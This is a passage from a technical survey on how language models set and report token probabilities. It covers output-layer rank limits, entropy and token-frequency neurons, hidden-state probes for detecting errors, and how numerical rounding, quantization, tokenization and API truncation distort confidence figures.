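To find out how much of this the output layer could explain, Izzo fitted a model that had no network and was restricted only in rank. It had one free hidden state for each context and one free row for each token, with 2,560 dimensions, the width of the 2.8-billion-parameter Pythia. It matched the frequencies far better than any trained Pythia model, including the 12-billion-parameter one. Izzo concludes that these distributions are close to low-rank, contrary to the hypothesis of Yang and colleagues, and that the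 networks do not fully use the rank they have.

The sample of 84,000 distributions is small compared with the about 300 billion predictions a Pythia model makes during training, and Izzo leaves open whether the low-rank fit would be as close on many more contexts. To match those distributions, the fit could adjust about 215 million numbers in the free hidden states alone. Half of the distributions also had an entropy of 0.24 nats or less, so one token had most of the probability, which makes them easier for a narrow output layer to match. A fit to high-entropy contexts alone would be a harder test.

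Total variation also gives little weight to rare tokens. If a model assigns a token 0.1% instead of 0.001%, the error adds only about 0.0005 to the distance, although the probability is wrong by a factor of 100. The true matrix of logprobs could therefore have a very high rank, as Yang and colleagues supposed, and still have a low-rank approximation with a very small total variation distance. Izzo's result limits how wrong the probabilities of likely tokens can be, but it doesn't rule out large relative errors for unlikely ones.

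### Other sources of the mismatch

Izzo tested several other explanations, including position within a training block. Pythia's training text comes in blocks of 2,048 tokens, and the model predicts each token only from earlier tokens in its block, so Izzo compared the model with frequencies counted only at the start of blocks. These did not match the model better, and counts that began one token or 1,024 tokens later gave almost identical errors.

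Chance in training explained more of the error than the low-rank output layer did. Izzo compared models of the same size that had started from different random weights and seen the text in a different order. For the 70-million-parameter model, the average difference between two such runs was larger than the average difference between the model and the training frequencies. For the two larger sizes in the comparison, the difference between runs was the smaller of the two, so much of their error was systematic.

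Some of the largest mismatches were not the model's fault. The 12-billion-parameter model shows several kinds of context:

| Context | Occurrences | Error | Entropy in training text | Entropy of model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A fixed template that introduces an answer with "A:" | 7,205,946 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| "there are some pretty serious challenges, like" | 1 | 1.00 | 0.00 | 6.15 |
| Java code that is about to name a text variable | 14,151 | 0.79 | 5.74 | 6.91 |
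| "ISI" followed by a blank line | 33,697 | 0.76 | 5.70 | 6.53 |

The sentence about challenges occurs once, so the count gives a probability of 1 to whatever followed it. The model spreads its probability over many possible challenges, which is surely the better prediction. Unreliable counts are a less likely explanation for the model's error in the bottom two contexts, because each occurs more than 10,000 times and the counts should be fairly reliable. Among contexts that frequent, the model's error tended to be larger where the training text was more uncertain, with a rank correlation of +0.81 between entropy and error.

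A narrow output layer would be expected to produce this pattern, but other evidence suggests a different cause. Among the frequent, high-entropy contexts, the error was smaller for longer inputs (correlation −0.70). The output layer is the same for short and long inputs, so the difference probably arises earlier in the network. Izzo suggests that longer inputs may let a transformer express more distributions. Training also gives short inputs little weight, since each block of 2,048 tokens contains only one prediction from a single token.

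The models are also much smaller than current ones, and Pythia's developers set the starting weights of the 6.9- and 12-billion-parameter versions incorrectly. That could have made the 12-billion-parameter model, the source of both correlations, worse than it should have been.

### Why ambiguous contexts are hard

Zucchet and colleagues propose that the output layer is one of several causes of error. They trained a small transformer (4 million parameters) on artificial text in which each word depended only on the previous two, so they knew the true probabilities. They measured a context's ambiguity by the exponential of the entropy, which equals $k$ when $k$ tokens are equally likely. Among contexts that occurred equally often, the model made larger errors on the more ambiguous ones. It consistently gave too much probability to words that could not follow, and its entropy was too high.

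They then changed one part of the set-up at a time:

| Change | Nearly certain contexts | Ambiguous contexts |
|---|---|---|
| Wider hidden state | Almost no change | Clear improvement |
| Training on the full true distribution instead of one sampled next word | Almost no change | Clear improvement |
| More parameters | Improvement | Improvement |
| More training steps | Improvement | Improvement |

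The top row fits the $2k$ rule and is some of the best evidence that the width of the hidden state affects a trained model's probabilities. The row below it shows that a similar error can come from outside the architecture. When only one word can follow, every training example moves the probabilities in the same direction, but when ten can follow, each example raises the probability of one word and lowers those of the other nine. These conflicting updates keep the probabilities from settling at their true values. The theory also predicts that, even without this noise, the error remaining late in training is roughly proportional to $k$.

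Zucchet and colleagues checked the pattern on natural text by comparing two base models, OLMo-2 1B and OLMo-2 13B, and treating the larger model's predictions as the truth. The models' predictions differed more in ambiguous contexts than in other contexts of similar frequency. Some rare contexts were exceptions because both models could copy the next token from earlier in the text. Zucchet and colleagues acknowledge that the larger model is only a rough substitute for the truth, and it may share errors with the smaller one.

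### Low rank that comes from training

A low-rank output layer causes little error if language has a low-rank structure. *Sequences of Logits Reveal the Low Rank Structure of Language Models* provides indirect evidence of such a structure by looking beyond the next token. Golowich, Liu and Shetty built a matrix with a row for each of many prompts and a column for each pair of a possible continuation and a possible next token. Each entry was the logit of that token after that prompt and continuation.

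Low-rank matrices approximated this larger matrix well in a range of models, even though the output layer doesn't force it to have a low rank. The strengths of its independent directions fell roughly as $i^{-\alpha}$, where $i$ is a direction's place in the order of strength. If $\alpha$ is above 0.5, then for any chosen accuracy some fixed rank is enough, however large the matrix becomes. OLMo-7B had an $\alpha$ of about 0.54. OLMo-1B had only 0.37 before training, and the low-rank structure appeared early in pretraining. The structure must be learned, because an untrained model has the same narrow output layer as a trained one.

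This makes it more plausible that text needs fewer dimensions than Yang and colleagues expected, in line with Izzo's fit. But the matrix describes what models predict, not how people write. A network that could learn only simple patterns would produce a low-rank matrix even if language were more complicated.

### Which quantities are at risk

In models with thousands of dimensions, the output layer can easily give the top token its correct probability and keep the right proportions among a moderate number of competitors. The exceptions are related words whose embeddings are awkwardly positioned, as when GPT-2 gave "Paris" 89% in a sentence where "Germany" was equally plausible. Tail probabilities are less accurate because most of the vocabulary shares the degrees of freedom left after the likely tokens' probabilities are set. Finlayson and colleagues improved sampling by correcting for these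 errors.

The entropy of the full distribution has the same problem because it counts every token. If the top token has a probability of 0.90, the entropy is 0.56 nats when ten other tokens share the remaining 0.10 equally and 1.25 nats when 10,000 do. An error that only moves probability around in the tail can therefore more than double the entropy without changing the top probability. Output-layer error affects a warning signal based on entropy more than one based on the chosen token's probability, but a developer can reduce the effect by computing the entropy over only the few leading candidates.

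## How the network sets its own confidence

In a wide model, the output layer allows almost any top-token probability, so the rest of the network determines the actual value. Confidence could be a by-product of how the network scores candidate tokens, if the gaps between their logits are wide in one context and narrow in another. Or some components could adjust the spread of the distribution separately from the choice of token. Researchers have found such components in models with up to 8 billion parameters.

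### Entropy neurons

Most models normalize the final vector before it reaches the output layer, a step the earlier examples left out. LayerNorm, the version in GPT-2, subtracts the average of the vector's entries and divides by their standard deviation. Llama models use RMSNorm, which skips the subtraction. Both give the vector a roughly constant length.

Let $r$ be the vector before normalization. Each neuron in the last feed-forward layer computes one number, its activation, and adds a fixed vector multiplied by that number to $r$. Most neurons thereby raise some tokens' logits relative to others. Stolfo, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Confidence Regulation Neurons in Language Models*, studied a few that barely do so, although their fixed vectors are unusually long. Training penalizes large weights, so these neurons probably help the model in some other way. Researchers call them entropy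 neurons, and they work in four steps:

1. The output layer nearly ignores some directions of the vector it receives. In GPT-2 Small, whose vector has 768 numbers, about a dozen directions have almost no effect on any logit.
2. Entropy neurons write almost entirely in those directions. They make $r$ longer without changing the parts that the output layer uses.
3. Normalization brings the longer vector back to the usual length, which shrinks the parts that matter.
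4. All logits shrink by about the same factor. Their order stays the same, but the gaps narrow and the entropy rises.

Suppose the vector in the Canberra example has a third entry, which the output layer ignores, so that $r = (2, 1, 0)$. Suppose also that normalization rescales every vector to a length of 1.118. The result is (1, 0.5, 0), which gives the original logits of 2, 1 and 0. If an entropy neuron adds 3.87 to the third entry of $r$, the length of $r$ doubles from 2.24 to 4.47. Normalization then gives (0.5, 0.25, 0.97), and the logits fall to 1, 0.5 and 0. The probability of "Canberra" drops from 0.665 to 0.506, the same as at a temperature of 2.

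In general, if a neuron adds a vector $u$ that the output layer ignores completely, it divides every logit by

$$T = \frac{\lVert r + u \rVert}{\lVert r \rVert}$$

An entropy neuron therefore acts as a temperature control inside the network. Its effect can change at every token, whereas developers usually choose one temperature for a whole text.

Such a control can lower the training loss. In the example, flattening the distribution raises the loss by 0.27 nats if "Canberra" comes next but lowers it by 0.73 nats if "Melbourne" does. If these were the only two outcomes, flattening would lower the average loss if "Canberra" came next less than 73% of the time. Stolfo and colleagues observed this trade-off in the strongest entropy neurons of GPT-2 Small and LLaMA2 7B. The neurons slightly raised the loss when the model was right and reduced it when the model was confidently wrong.

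### Testing the mechanism

To test the explanation, the researchers fixed a neuron's activation at its average and measured how much the loss changed on 25,600 tokens of web text. They then repeated the test with the normalization's divisor held constant, so that the neuron could no longer act through the length of the vector. This made the change in loss much smaller for the six entropy neurons they had selected in GPT-2 Small, but made no significant difference for 100 randomly chosen neurons.

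Entropy neurons have been found in GPT-2, Pythia, Phi-2, Gemma 2B and LLaMA2 7B. Normalization accounted for about 80% of their effect in GPT-2 Small, Phi-2 and LLaMA2 7B, but only 30–40% in Pythia and Gemma.

The ignored directions may partly be a side effect of training. Stolfo and colleagues compared two versions of a small Pythia model that differed only in dropout, which randomly switches off parts of the network during training. The version trained with dropout had weaker directions in its output layer overall, and the difference was largest for roughly the ten weakest.

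### Token frequency neurons

A second group of neurons acts on the logits directly. These token frequency neurons raise or lower each token's logit in proportion to the logarithm of its overall frequency in text. If $f_i$ is the frequency of token $i$ and $a$ is the strength of the push, the new probabilities are

$$p_i' \propto p_i\, f_i^{\,a}$$

Suppose that "Canberra", "Sydney" and "Melbourne" have relative frequencies of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.3. With $a = 1$, the two kinds of neuron change the example as follows:

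| Token | Original | After the entropy neuron | After the token frequency neuron |
|---|---|---|---|
| Canberra | 0.665 | 0.506 | 0.471 |
| Sydney | 0.245 | 0.307 | 0.433 |
| Melbourne | 0.090 | 0.186 | 0.096 |
| **Entropy (nats)** | 0.83 | 1.02 | 0.94 |

Both neurons reduce confidence in "Canberra", but the token frequency neuron shifts most of the lost probability to "Sydney", the most common word. With $a = 2$, "Sydney" would become the most probable word. This could be one source of the word-frequency effects described earlier.

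Stolfo and colleagues studied these neurons mainly in Pythia 410M because its training text is public, so they could count how often each token appears. The less certain the model was, the closer its output tended to be to the overall token frequencies. One neuron unexpectedly moved the output toward those frequencies by suppressing common tokens and promoting rare ones. The researchers infer that the model predicts common tokens more often than their frequency warrants, so correcting its output means lowering their probability.

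### Repeated text

Entropy neurons are easy to observe when text repeats. When a passage appears twice, attention components called induction heads let a model predict most of the second copy by finding the earlier occurrence and copying what followed. Copying is usually right but can fail badly, for example when a text mentions "Mr. Smith" and the next "Mr." is somebody else.

Stolfo and colleagues gave GPT-2 Small sequences of 100 tokens, each followed by an exact copy. Loss and entropy fell sharply in the second half, while the activations of four of the six entropy neurons changed substantially. Holding one of these neurons at its first-half average reduced entropy by up to a further 70%. In ordinary web text with short repeated phrases, the reduction was at most 20%.

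The same neuron depended on the induction heads. Its activation in the second half fell from about 9 to about 4 when the researchers disabled the main induction head. It fell only to about 8 when they replaced the head's output with its average during repetition, which removes most information about which token to copy. The neuron therefore seems to respond mostly to a general signal of repetition, though the researchers call this evidence preliminary. This is the clearest case of a network adjusting its confidence to the situation separately from its choice of token.

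### Later tests

If the mechanism is right, removing normalization should disable the entropy neurons. In *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time*, Baroni, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025) replaced the variable divisor in GPT-2 models with a constant, one normalization step at a time, and fine-tuned the models to adapt. GPT-2 Medium ended with a loss only 0.025 nats higher than a control with the same amount of fine-tuning. But fixing the activations of its three strongest entropy neurons no longer changed the loss. The average entropy of its output fell from 2.86 in the original model to 2.53, and its calibration error rose to 0.034. Baroni and colleagues think the increase in overconfidence is too large to come only from disabling these neurons.

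The experiment shows how the first two views can both be right, since a token probability can depend on the architecture and also carry information about uncertainty. Entropy neurons depend on two features of the architecture, a normalization step and a set of directions that the output layer ignores. Through these features, the network can lower its confidence where its predictions are risky. But under the rank limit, the ignored directions leave fewer dimensions for distinguishing tokens.

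Tighidet, Mogini and colleagues (2025), in *Context Copying Modulation*, extended the search to Llama-3-8B and Mistral-7B, among other models. Llama-3-8B had neurons that wrote to the ignored directions, but these neurons lacked the unusually large weights seen in GPT-2. To test what the neurons do, the researchers gave each model a false statement such as "Paris is the capital of Italy" and asked it to complete the same sentence. When they fixed the entropy neurons at their average activation, more answers copied the false statement, which suggests that the neurons normally restrain copying.

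The effect was small. In Phi-1.5, 0.4% of the answers that had followed the model's own knowledge switched to the false statement, compared with 0.2% after the same treatment of random neurons. Among answers that had followed neither source, 2.5% switched, compared with 0.3% for random neurons. A change of temperature alone cannot explain these switches, because the models always output their most probable token and temperature does not affect which token that is. These neurons must therefore also have some effect on the order of the logits. In Mistral-7B and Pythia, the overall effect was harder to distinguish from that of random neurons.

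*How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs* (2025) disputes that entropy neurons explain why post-trained models differ in confidence from base models. The study found largely the same entropy neurons in both kinds of model, with very similar weights. Post-training could still change how strongly these neurons activate, since that depends on earlier layers.

### Do recall and uncertainty share components?

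Entropy neurons act at the very end of the network, on signals from earlier layers. *SCIURus* (Teplica, Liu and colleagues, NAACL 2025) investigates whether those signals come from the same components that recall facts. The study tested eight Llama and Gemma models with 2 to 13 billion parameters on five datasets, most of which test factual recall.

They measured uncertainty with a probe, a small classifier that takes a network's internal vectors as input, in this case the last layer's output. Like the predictor that Kadavath and colleagues trained, the probe estimated from the question alone how often the model would answer correctly.

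The main method, causal tracing, compares three runs. The first is normal. In the second, the researchers replaced the input vectors for the subject of the question with zeros, which removed the information needed to answer. In the third, they kept this damage but restored the original vector at one place in the network. If recall and uncertainty share components, restoring a place that recovers half of the correct answer's lost probability $m$ should also recover half of the probe's lost confidence $p$:

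$$\frac{m_{\text{restored}} - m_{\text{corrupted}}}{m_{\text{clean}} - m_{\text{corrupted}}} = \frac{p_{\text{restored}} - p_{\text{corrupted}}}{p_{\text{clean}} - p_{\text{corrupted}}}$$

In most cases, this rule explained more than 60% of the variation in the correct answer's probability. The researchers also switched off single layers and compared the resulting loss of accuracy with the change in the probe's output. The two matched better than chance in 36 of 38 combinations of model and dataset, but in the median case one explained only a third of the variation in the other.

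Teplica and colleagues conclude that uncertainty about a fact comes from the process of recalling it, not from a separate check. Some overlap between recall and uncertainty is built into the design, because the probe reads the same final vector that produces the answer. The causal tracing also excluded questions for which the model gave the correct answer a probability of 5% or less, so it provides little evidence about confident errors. Because the probe doesn't measure token probability, the study shows that the model contains usable information about uncertainty, but not that its output conveys this information.

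Confidence that a model states in words seems to come from a different mechanism. Kumaran, Conmy and colleagues (2026) studied Google's Gemma 3 27B and two other models in *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence?* In their prompts, a line break followed the answer. When they replaced the vector at that line break with the vector from a low-confidence example, the model stated lower confidence, although the question and answer stayed the same. Interventions at the position that produced the first answer token had no such effect.

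The vector after the answer explained 38% of the variation in stated confidence, while six measures based on the answer's token probabilities together explained 10%. Kumaran and colleagues interpret this as a sign that stated confidence reflects a richer evaluation of the answer. But stated confidence was worse than the answer's average logprob at ranking correct answers above incorrect ones, with an AUROC of 0.71 compared with 0.75.

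### Does the output lose knowledge about errors?

The output layer can lose very little information. It turns a hidden state of a few thousand numbers into tens of thousands of logits, so anyone who has all the logits can in principle recover nearly the whole hidden state, except for the directions that the layer almost ignores. But developers usually record only the chosen token's probability, which can easily leave out information that the full set of logits contains. Probes can measure how much is left out, though *What do your logits know?* (2026) cautions that a successful probe shows that information is available, not that the model uses it.

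For multiple-choice questions with lettered options, the output probabilities are good at identifying right answers. Armstrong, Ayoobi and colleagues (2026), in *Do Hidden States Know More Than the Model Says?*, took the average difference between the hidden states of right and wrong answers to 50 questions and used this direction to judge new answers. Across 12 models and three knowledge benchmarks, this was less accurate than the best method based on the letters' probabilities in all 36 comparisons, by 3.4 to 26 percentage points. It was more accurate than the probability of the answer's full text in 34 of them. So the output did contain information about which answer was right, but the probability of the full text was a poor measure of it.

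The exception was common misconceptions, tested with TruthfulQA, where the direction beat the output in 11 of the 12 models, by up to 41.3 points. A direction computed from the answers alone, without the questions, kept 96% of the accuracy. This suggests that the hidden state encodes whether a statement sounds true, while the output of smaller models still favours the popular falsehood. The direction no longer had an advantage in Qwen2.5-14B, one of the larger models.

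*Can Linear Probes Measure LLM Uncertainty?* (2025) also found little difference in ranking. In one set of results, the highest option probability had an AUROC of 0.809, while probes scored between 0.72 and 0.81. The probes initially had calibration errors of 0.02 to 0.05, compared with 0.12 for the option probability. After recalibration, both had errors of 0.02 to 0.03, so the raw probability contained nearly the same information as the probes but on the wrong scale.

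Other studies did find that a model can encode the right answer and still give a wrong one. In *Bridging the Knowledge-Prediction Gap in LLMs on Multiple-Choice Questions* (2025), probes trained to identify the correct options were more accurate than the models' own answers. Such probes can also learn patterns in the benchmark itself, so the gap may overstate how often this happens. *Attention Deficits in Language Models* (2026) gives a clearer example from a test in which a model has to report one of several competing values. When the model reported the wrong value, a probe on the last layer still recovered the right one 73.9% of the time, about 37 times the chance rate.

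What a developer gains from the hidden state depends on what else is available. Li, Ma and Wang (2026), in *Detecting Errors in Large Language Model Responses*, first combined everything they could collect without it, including token probabilities, agreement among repeated answers, and the text of the question and answer. They then added a probe of the hidden state. One task asked Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B to recall cybersecurity identifiers, and the other used multiple-choice questions. The table gives the AUROC for detecting errors:

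| Model and task | Without hidden state | Hidden state alone | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, identifiers | 0.989 | 0.944 | 0.991 |
| Llama, identifiers | 0.971 | 0.915 | 0.975 |
| Qwen, multiple choice | 0.820 | 0.829 | 0.849 |
| Llama, multiple choice | 0.747 | 0.792 | 0.806 |

The identifier task left almost no room for improvement, because the generated identifier alone was nearly enough to predict whether it was real. On the more informative multiple-choice task, the hidden state added 0.03 for Qwen and 0.06 for Llama, though Llama's gain fell to 0.04 once the comparison included its full written response. So the hidden state does contain some information about errors that the other signals lack, but much less than its score alone would suggest.

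Sometimes the output layer makes confidence easier to measure. *One Size Does Not Fit All* (2026) tried to predict whether a model could safely stop computing at an intermediate layer. A linear classifier on all 896 numbers of the internal vector had an AUROC of 0.59 to 0.75, while a confidence score computed after the output layer had an AUROC of 0.78 to 0.85. One likely reason is that the top token's probability depends on which of many logits is largest, and no single direction in the vector can capture that.

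The hidden state has its clearest advantage before the answer appears. In *No Answer Needed*, Moreno Cencerrado, Gonzalvez Hawthorne and colleagues (2025) trained probes on the hidden states of models with 7 to 70 billion parameters, recorded after the model had read a trivia question but before it wrote anything. The probes predicted correctness better than the models' stated confidence did, including on other kinds of factual questions. *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (2026) examined responses that had not yet stated an answer after 48 tokens. Hidden states predicted whether the eventual answer would be right with an AUROC of 0.758, compared with 0.641 for a text-only classifier and 0.515, near chance, for the logprobs of the tokens so far. Early token probabilities mostly reflect how to phrase the next step, so they are poor predictors of whether the eventual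 answer will be right.

Some errors may be undetectable from the hidden state. In *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026), hidden states improved predictions of correctness by at most about three percentage points over features of the prompt. The paper points out that a model must represent whether it will refuse a question, because its own computation determines the refusal, but it need not represent whether its answer is correct.

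## Rounding, tokenization and the limits of what an API reports

The probability a developer logs may differ from the one the network computed, even when the network's confidence is sensible. Computers store logits and weights with limited precision. The way a tokenizer splits an answer determines which probability the developer should look up, and the application programming interfaces (APIs) of commercial models return only part of the distribution. The resulting errors can be as small as a fraction of a percentage point or large enough to reverse the answer.

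### Rounded logits

Most language models run in bfloat16 (BF16), a 16-bit number format with one sign bit, eight exponent bits and seven fraction bits. Seven fraction bits allow $2^7 = 128$ evenly spaced values from each power of two up to the next. Between 16 and 32 the spacing is $16/128 = 0.125$, so a logit can be 20 or 20.125 but nothing in between.

Suppose two tokens with logits near 20 share all the probability. The leading token's probability depends only on the gap between the logits, which has to be a multiple of 0.125:

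| Gap between logits | 0 | 0.125 | 0.25 | 0.375 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probability of the leading token | 0.500 | 0.531 | 0.562 | 0.593 |

BF16 rounds a logit of 20.06 to 20, so its lead over a logit of exactly 20 disappears. It rounds 20.07 to 20.125, which widens the lead from 0.07 to 0.125. The steps between available probabilities get smaller at higher probabilities, but the values nearest a 90% threshold are still 0.893 and 0.905.

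In BF16, the spacing between representable values is 0.0625 for logits between 8 and 16, and 0.25 for logits between 32 and 64. Adding the same amount to every logit therefore can make the probabilities coarser, although it would leave them unchanged in exact arithmetic.

Software can avoid the problem by computing and keeping the logits in FP32, a 32-bit format with 23 fraction bits. The spacing between representable values near 20 is then about 0.000002. Some programs convert to FP32 only for the softmax, which doesn't recover the lost precision if they have already rounded the logits.

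*Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?* (Yuan, Li and colleagues, 2025) shows these rounding steps in a real model. In one BF16 run, the two leading candidates for the next word were "know" at 49.75% and "have" at 43.91%. Their ratio is 1.133, or $e^{0.125}$, so their logits differed by 0.125, which is exactly one step. The gaps to the next three candidates are also multiples of 0.125. In a second run on the same question, "have" and "know" were nearly tied at 46.65% and 46.64%, and the model wrote "have" instead.

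### Why identical prompts give different probabilities

The two runs differed because computers round after each addition, so the order of the additions can change the sum. Just above 1, BF16 values are 0.0078 apart. Adding 0.0016 to 1 and then adding 0.0027 gives 1, because each result rounds back down to 1. But adding the two small numbers first gives 0.0043, which is more than half that gap, so adding 1 then gives a total that rounds up to 1.0078. In FP32 both orders give the same result in this example, though other sums can still differ slightly.

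A graphics processor (GPU) splits long sums into parts and adds them in parallel. The split can depend on the type and number of GPUs and on the batch size, the number of requests processed together. A user's token probabilities can therefore depend on how busy the server is.

Yuan and colleagues measured the effect in four models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, two of them trained to reason at length. They tested the models on five sets of mathematics and programming problems, always taking the most probable token. Each model ran in 12 set-ups, which varied the type of GPU (two types), the number of GPUs (two or four) and the batch size (three sizes). They ran all 12 set-ups in BF16, FP32 and FP16, a 16-bit format with ten fraction bits. The last two columns below are for one of the reasoning models, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, on 500 mathematics problems.

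| Format | Spacing of logits near 20 | Standard deviation of the top token's probability | Problems on which the responses diverged | Average position of the first different token |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BF16 | 0.125 | 0.2–0.6 points | 99.6% | 65 |
| FP16 | 0.016 | 0.03–0.09 points | 86.0% | 395 |
| FP32 | 0.000002 | Near zero | 5.8% | 1,826 |

The third column probably understates the effect on close decisions. It averages over all the tokens before the responses diverged, and many of those tokens must have had probabilities near 1, which can hardly change. The probability of "know" fell by three percentage points between the two runs.

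Small differences can also have large consequences in long responses. Once one token changes, the model continues from different text, and its confidence in the final answer may change too. On a 30-problem mathematics competition, the same reasoning model's accuracy had a standard deviation of 9 percentage points across the BF16 set-ups and zero in FP32. For the two models that don't reason at length, the standard deviation in BF16 was about 2 points.

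Some of the problem remains when researchers sample several answers. Yuan and colleagues warn that researchers who estimate a model's uncertainty from the spread of repeated runs may count rounding noise as part of that uncertainty. In their own sampling tests, though, average accuracy varied somewhat between set-ups even in FP32, so part of the spread is ordinary sampling noise.

Running everything in FP32 nearly eliminates the differences but doubles memory use and running time compared with BF16. Yuan and colleagues propose storing the weights in BF16 and converting each one to FP32 just before using it. This method uses 34% less memory than full FP32, and at most 3.4% of the responses diverged. Customers of commercial APIs usually can't choose the numerical precision.

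### Storing weights in fewer bits

Quantization saves memory by storing each weight in fewer bits, often eight or four. Unlike rounding logits, it permanently changes the function the model computes. In the simplest method, a small group of weights shares one scale, and each weight is rounded to the nearest available level. If the largest weight in a 4-bit group is 0.7, the levels are 0.1 apart, and a weight of 0.04 becomes zero.

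Khan, L and Misri (2026), in *Bits or permutations?*, simulated this method in two small models, Qwen3-0.6B and Qwen3-1.7B. They used 1,200 multiple-choice questions and took the probability of the chosen letter as the confidence:

| Bits per weight | 0.6B accuracy | 0.6B ECE | 0.6B AUROC | 1.7B accuracy | 1.7B ECE | 1.7B AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 49% | 0.18 | 0.69 | 67% | 0.24 | 0.78 |
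| 8 | 49% | 0.18 | 0.68 | 67% | 0.24 | 0.78 |
| 6 | 51% | 0.17 | 0.69 | 68% | 0.24 | 0.78 |
| 4 | 35% | 0.33 | 0.56 | 62% | 0.28 | 0.75 |
| 3 | 25% | 0.51 | 0.50 | 27% | 0.35 | 0.50 |

Rounding to eight bits changed almost nothing on average. At four bits, the smaller model's accuracy fell by 14 points while its average confidence stayed at 68%, which explains nearly all of the rise in calibration error. Its confidence also became worse at ranking correct answers above incorrect ones, so adjusting the temperature would not have been enough to make that confidence as useful as before.

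One reason was a bias toward particular answer positions. When Khan and colleagues asked the 4-bit model what would be most useful in a power failure, it chose option A under all four orders of the options, whichever item was listed there. Averaging the probabilities over four orders reduced the model's calibration error on the full set of questions from 0.33 to 0.09 and raised its AUROC from 0.56 to 0.66, but required running each question four times.

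A model's accuracy can stay nearly the same while its individual answers change. *One Model, Two Precisions* (Khan and T, 2026) compared the 16-bit Qwen3-0.6B with an 8-bit copy on 8,398 questions. The original was 49.6% accurate and the copy 49.5%, but they gave different answers to 5% of the questions.

Quantizing to four bits does less damage on average with better methods and larger models, but it still changes individual probabilities. Yang, Hou and colleagues (2026), in *Target-Aware Calibration Data Selection for Preserving Uncertainty in Quantized Language Models*, tested eight models with 0.5 to 8 billion parameters on nine datasets. With four standard 4-bit set-ups, calibration error was higher than in the original model in 58–67% of model-dataset combinations and the same or lower in the rest. The gap between the probabilities of the top two options shifted by 0.14 to 0.19 on average.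 If there are only two options, this changes the top option's probability by 7 to 10 percentage points.

On the six datasets where every question had an answer, the quantized models chose a different option from the originals in about one case in six. They were still more confident when right than when wrong, by about 12 points on average, compared with 13.5 points for the original models.

Fitting a temperature to each quantized model and dataset brought the average calibration error below that of the original, uncorrected model. It could not restore answers that quantization had changed, because temperature never changes which option is most probable. Some quantization methods use sample texts to decide how to round the weights, and the choice of texts matters. On questions that might have no answer, a model quantized with Wikipedia text agreed 74% of the time with the original about whether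 to answer. Including many examples in the sample texts on which the original model was unsure raised this to 85%.

Other studies mostly found small average effects. *Revisiting Uncertainty Estimation and Calibration of Large Language Models* (Tao, Dong and colleagues, 2025) compared Qwen3 models with their 8-bit versions and with versions made using AWQ, a common 4-bit method. Calibration and ranking usually changed by less than 5%, with larger effects in smaller models. *Quantisation Reshapes the Metacognitive Geometry of Language Models* (Cacioli, 2026) tested Llama-3-8B on the same 3,000 trivia questions at about 5 bits and at 16 bits. Across four subject areas, AUROC ranged from 0.62 to 0.71 at about 5 bits and from 0.64 to 0.68 at 16 bits, and the areas ranked in the same order at both precisions.

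*Interpreting the Effects of Quantization on LLMs* (2025) reports that quantization changed average confidence little overall, but lowered it by 10–13% for some 4-bit models on particular datasets. In *Uncertainty-Aware Calibrated Clinical Text Classification with Large Language Models* (2025), 4-bit quantization of Mistral-7B lowered the AUROC from 0.98 to 0.94 and raised the calibration error from 0.15 to 0.26. Developers therefore need to test the quantized version on their own task. *Hierarchical Group-Conditional Conformal Risk Control for Selective Prediction in Language Models* (2026) found that thresholds fitted to each quantized model kept the risk of error below a 10% target at 16, 8 and 4 bits, although the share of questions answered varied more.

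### How tokenization affects the number

Tokenization can cause much larger errors than rounding, because a developer may look up the probability of the wrong token or of only part of an answer.

A tokenizer's vocabulary usually allows several ways to spell the same word. "Canberra" might be one token, or "Can" followed by "berra", or a series of single letters. The word's probability is the sum of the probabilities of all these sequences. One sequence usually accounts for most of this sum, because the tokenizer nearly always splits a word the same way in the training text.

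Leading spaces are a more common source of mistakes. Many tokenizers treat "B" and " B", with a space in front, as unrelated tokens. Suppose a prompt ends with "Answer:" and the model gives these probabilities:

| Letter | With a leading space | Without a space | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.20 | 0.03 | 0.23 |
| B | 0.70 | 0.01 | 0.71 |

Looking up only the letters without spaces and rescaling their probabilities to sum to one gives A 75%, but counting the letters both with and without spaces gives B 76%. A simple check is to record the total probability of the listed tokens before rescaling, which is only 4% here. In Khan and colleagues' study, the four answer letters had 79% of the smaller model's probability at 16 bits and 57% at 4 bits, a difference that rescaling hides.

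The first token's probability can also be misleading when a right and a wrong answer share that token. Suppose a model has to name the capital of Costa Rica. It gives "San" a probability of 0.95, and after "San" it gives "José" 0.60 and "Salvador" 0.38. A system that logs only the first token records 95% confidence, but the probability of "San José" is $0.95 \times 0.60 = 0.57$.

Correcting for length can introduce the opposite problem. Suppose a name takes four tokens, where the first has a probability of 0.50 and the other three are certain once the name has begun. The name's probability is 0.50, but the usual length correction, which here takes the fourth root, gives 0.84. If the tokenizer had a single token for the name, both figures would be 0.50. Tao and colleagues used this length-corrected measure, as have many others, so differences between models with different tokenizers may partly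 reflect how the tokenizers split words.

Tokenization can change which answer a model is most likely to give when the temperature is below 1. Suppose the model gives "Managua" a probability of 0.40, "San José" 0.30 and "San Salvador" 0.30. At a temperature of 0.5, each probability is squared and rescaled. If every name were a single token, Managua's probability would rise to 0.47. But if the other two names both begin with the token "San", the model first samples between "San" at 0.60 and "Managua" at 0.40. Squaring and rescaling turns these into 0.69 and 0.31, so San José and San Salvador end up with 0.35 each and overtake Managua. At a temperature of 1, the split doesn't change the probability of any name.

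### What the API leaves out

An API that supports logprobs typically returns them only for the most likely tokens at each position, such as the top 20 in the tests by Toney-Wails and Wails. This limit affects the entropy but not the returned probabilities, which the provider computes over the full vocabulary.

Let $m$ be the total probability of the missing tokens and $V$ the size of the vocabulary. If one treats all the missing tokens as a single outcome, as Toney-Wails and Wails did, the true entropy is

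$$H = H_{\text{reported}} + m\,H_{\text{missing}}, \qquad 0 \le H_{\text{missing}} \le \ln(V-20)$$

where $H_{\text{missing}}$ is the entropy of the missing tokens' probabilities after rescaling them to sum to one. The reported figure is therefore never too high, and it is too low by at most $m\ln(V-20)$. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, the largest possible error is 0.12 nats if 1% of the probability is missing and 1.15 nats if 10% is missing.

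The probability of the twentieth token, $p_{20}$, gives a lower limit on the error as well. No missing token can be more likely than that, so when $m$ is larger than $p_{20}$,

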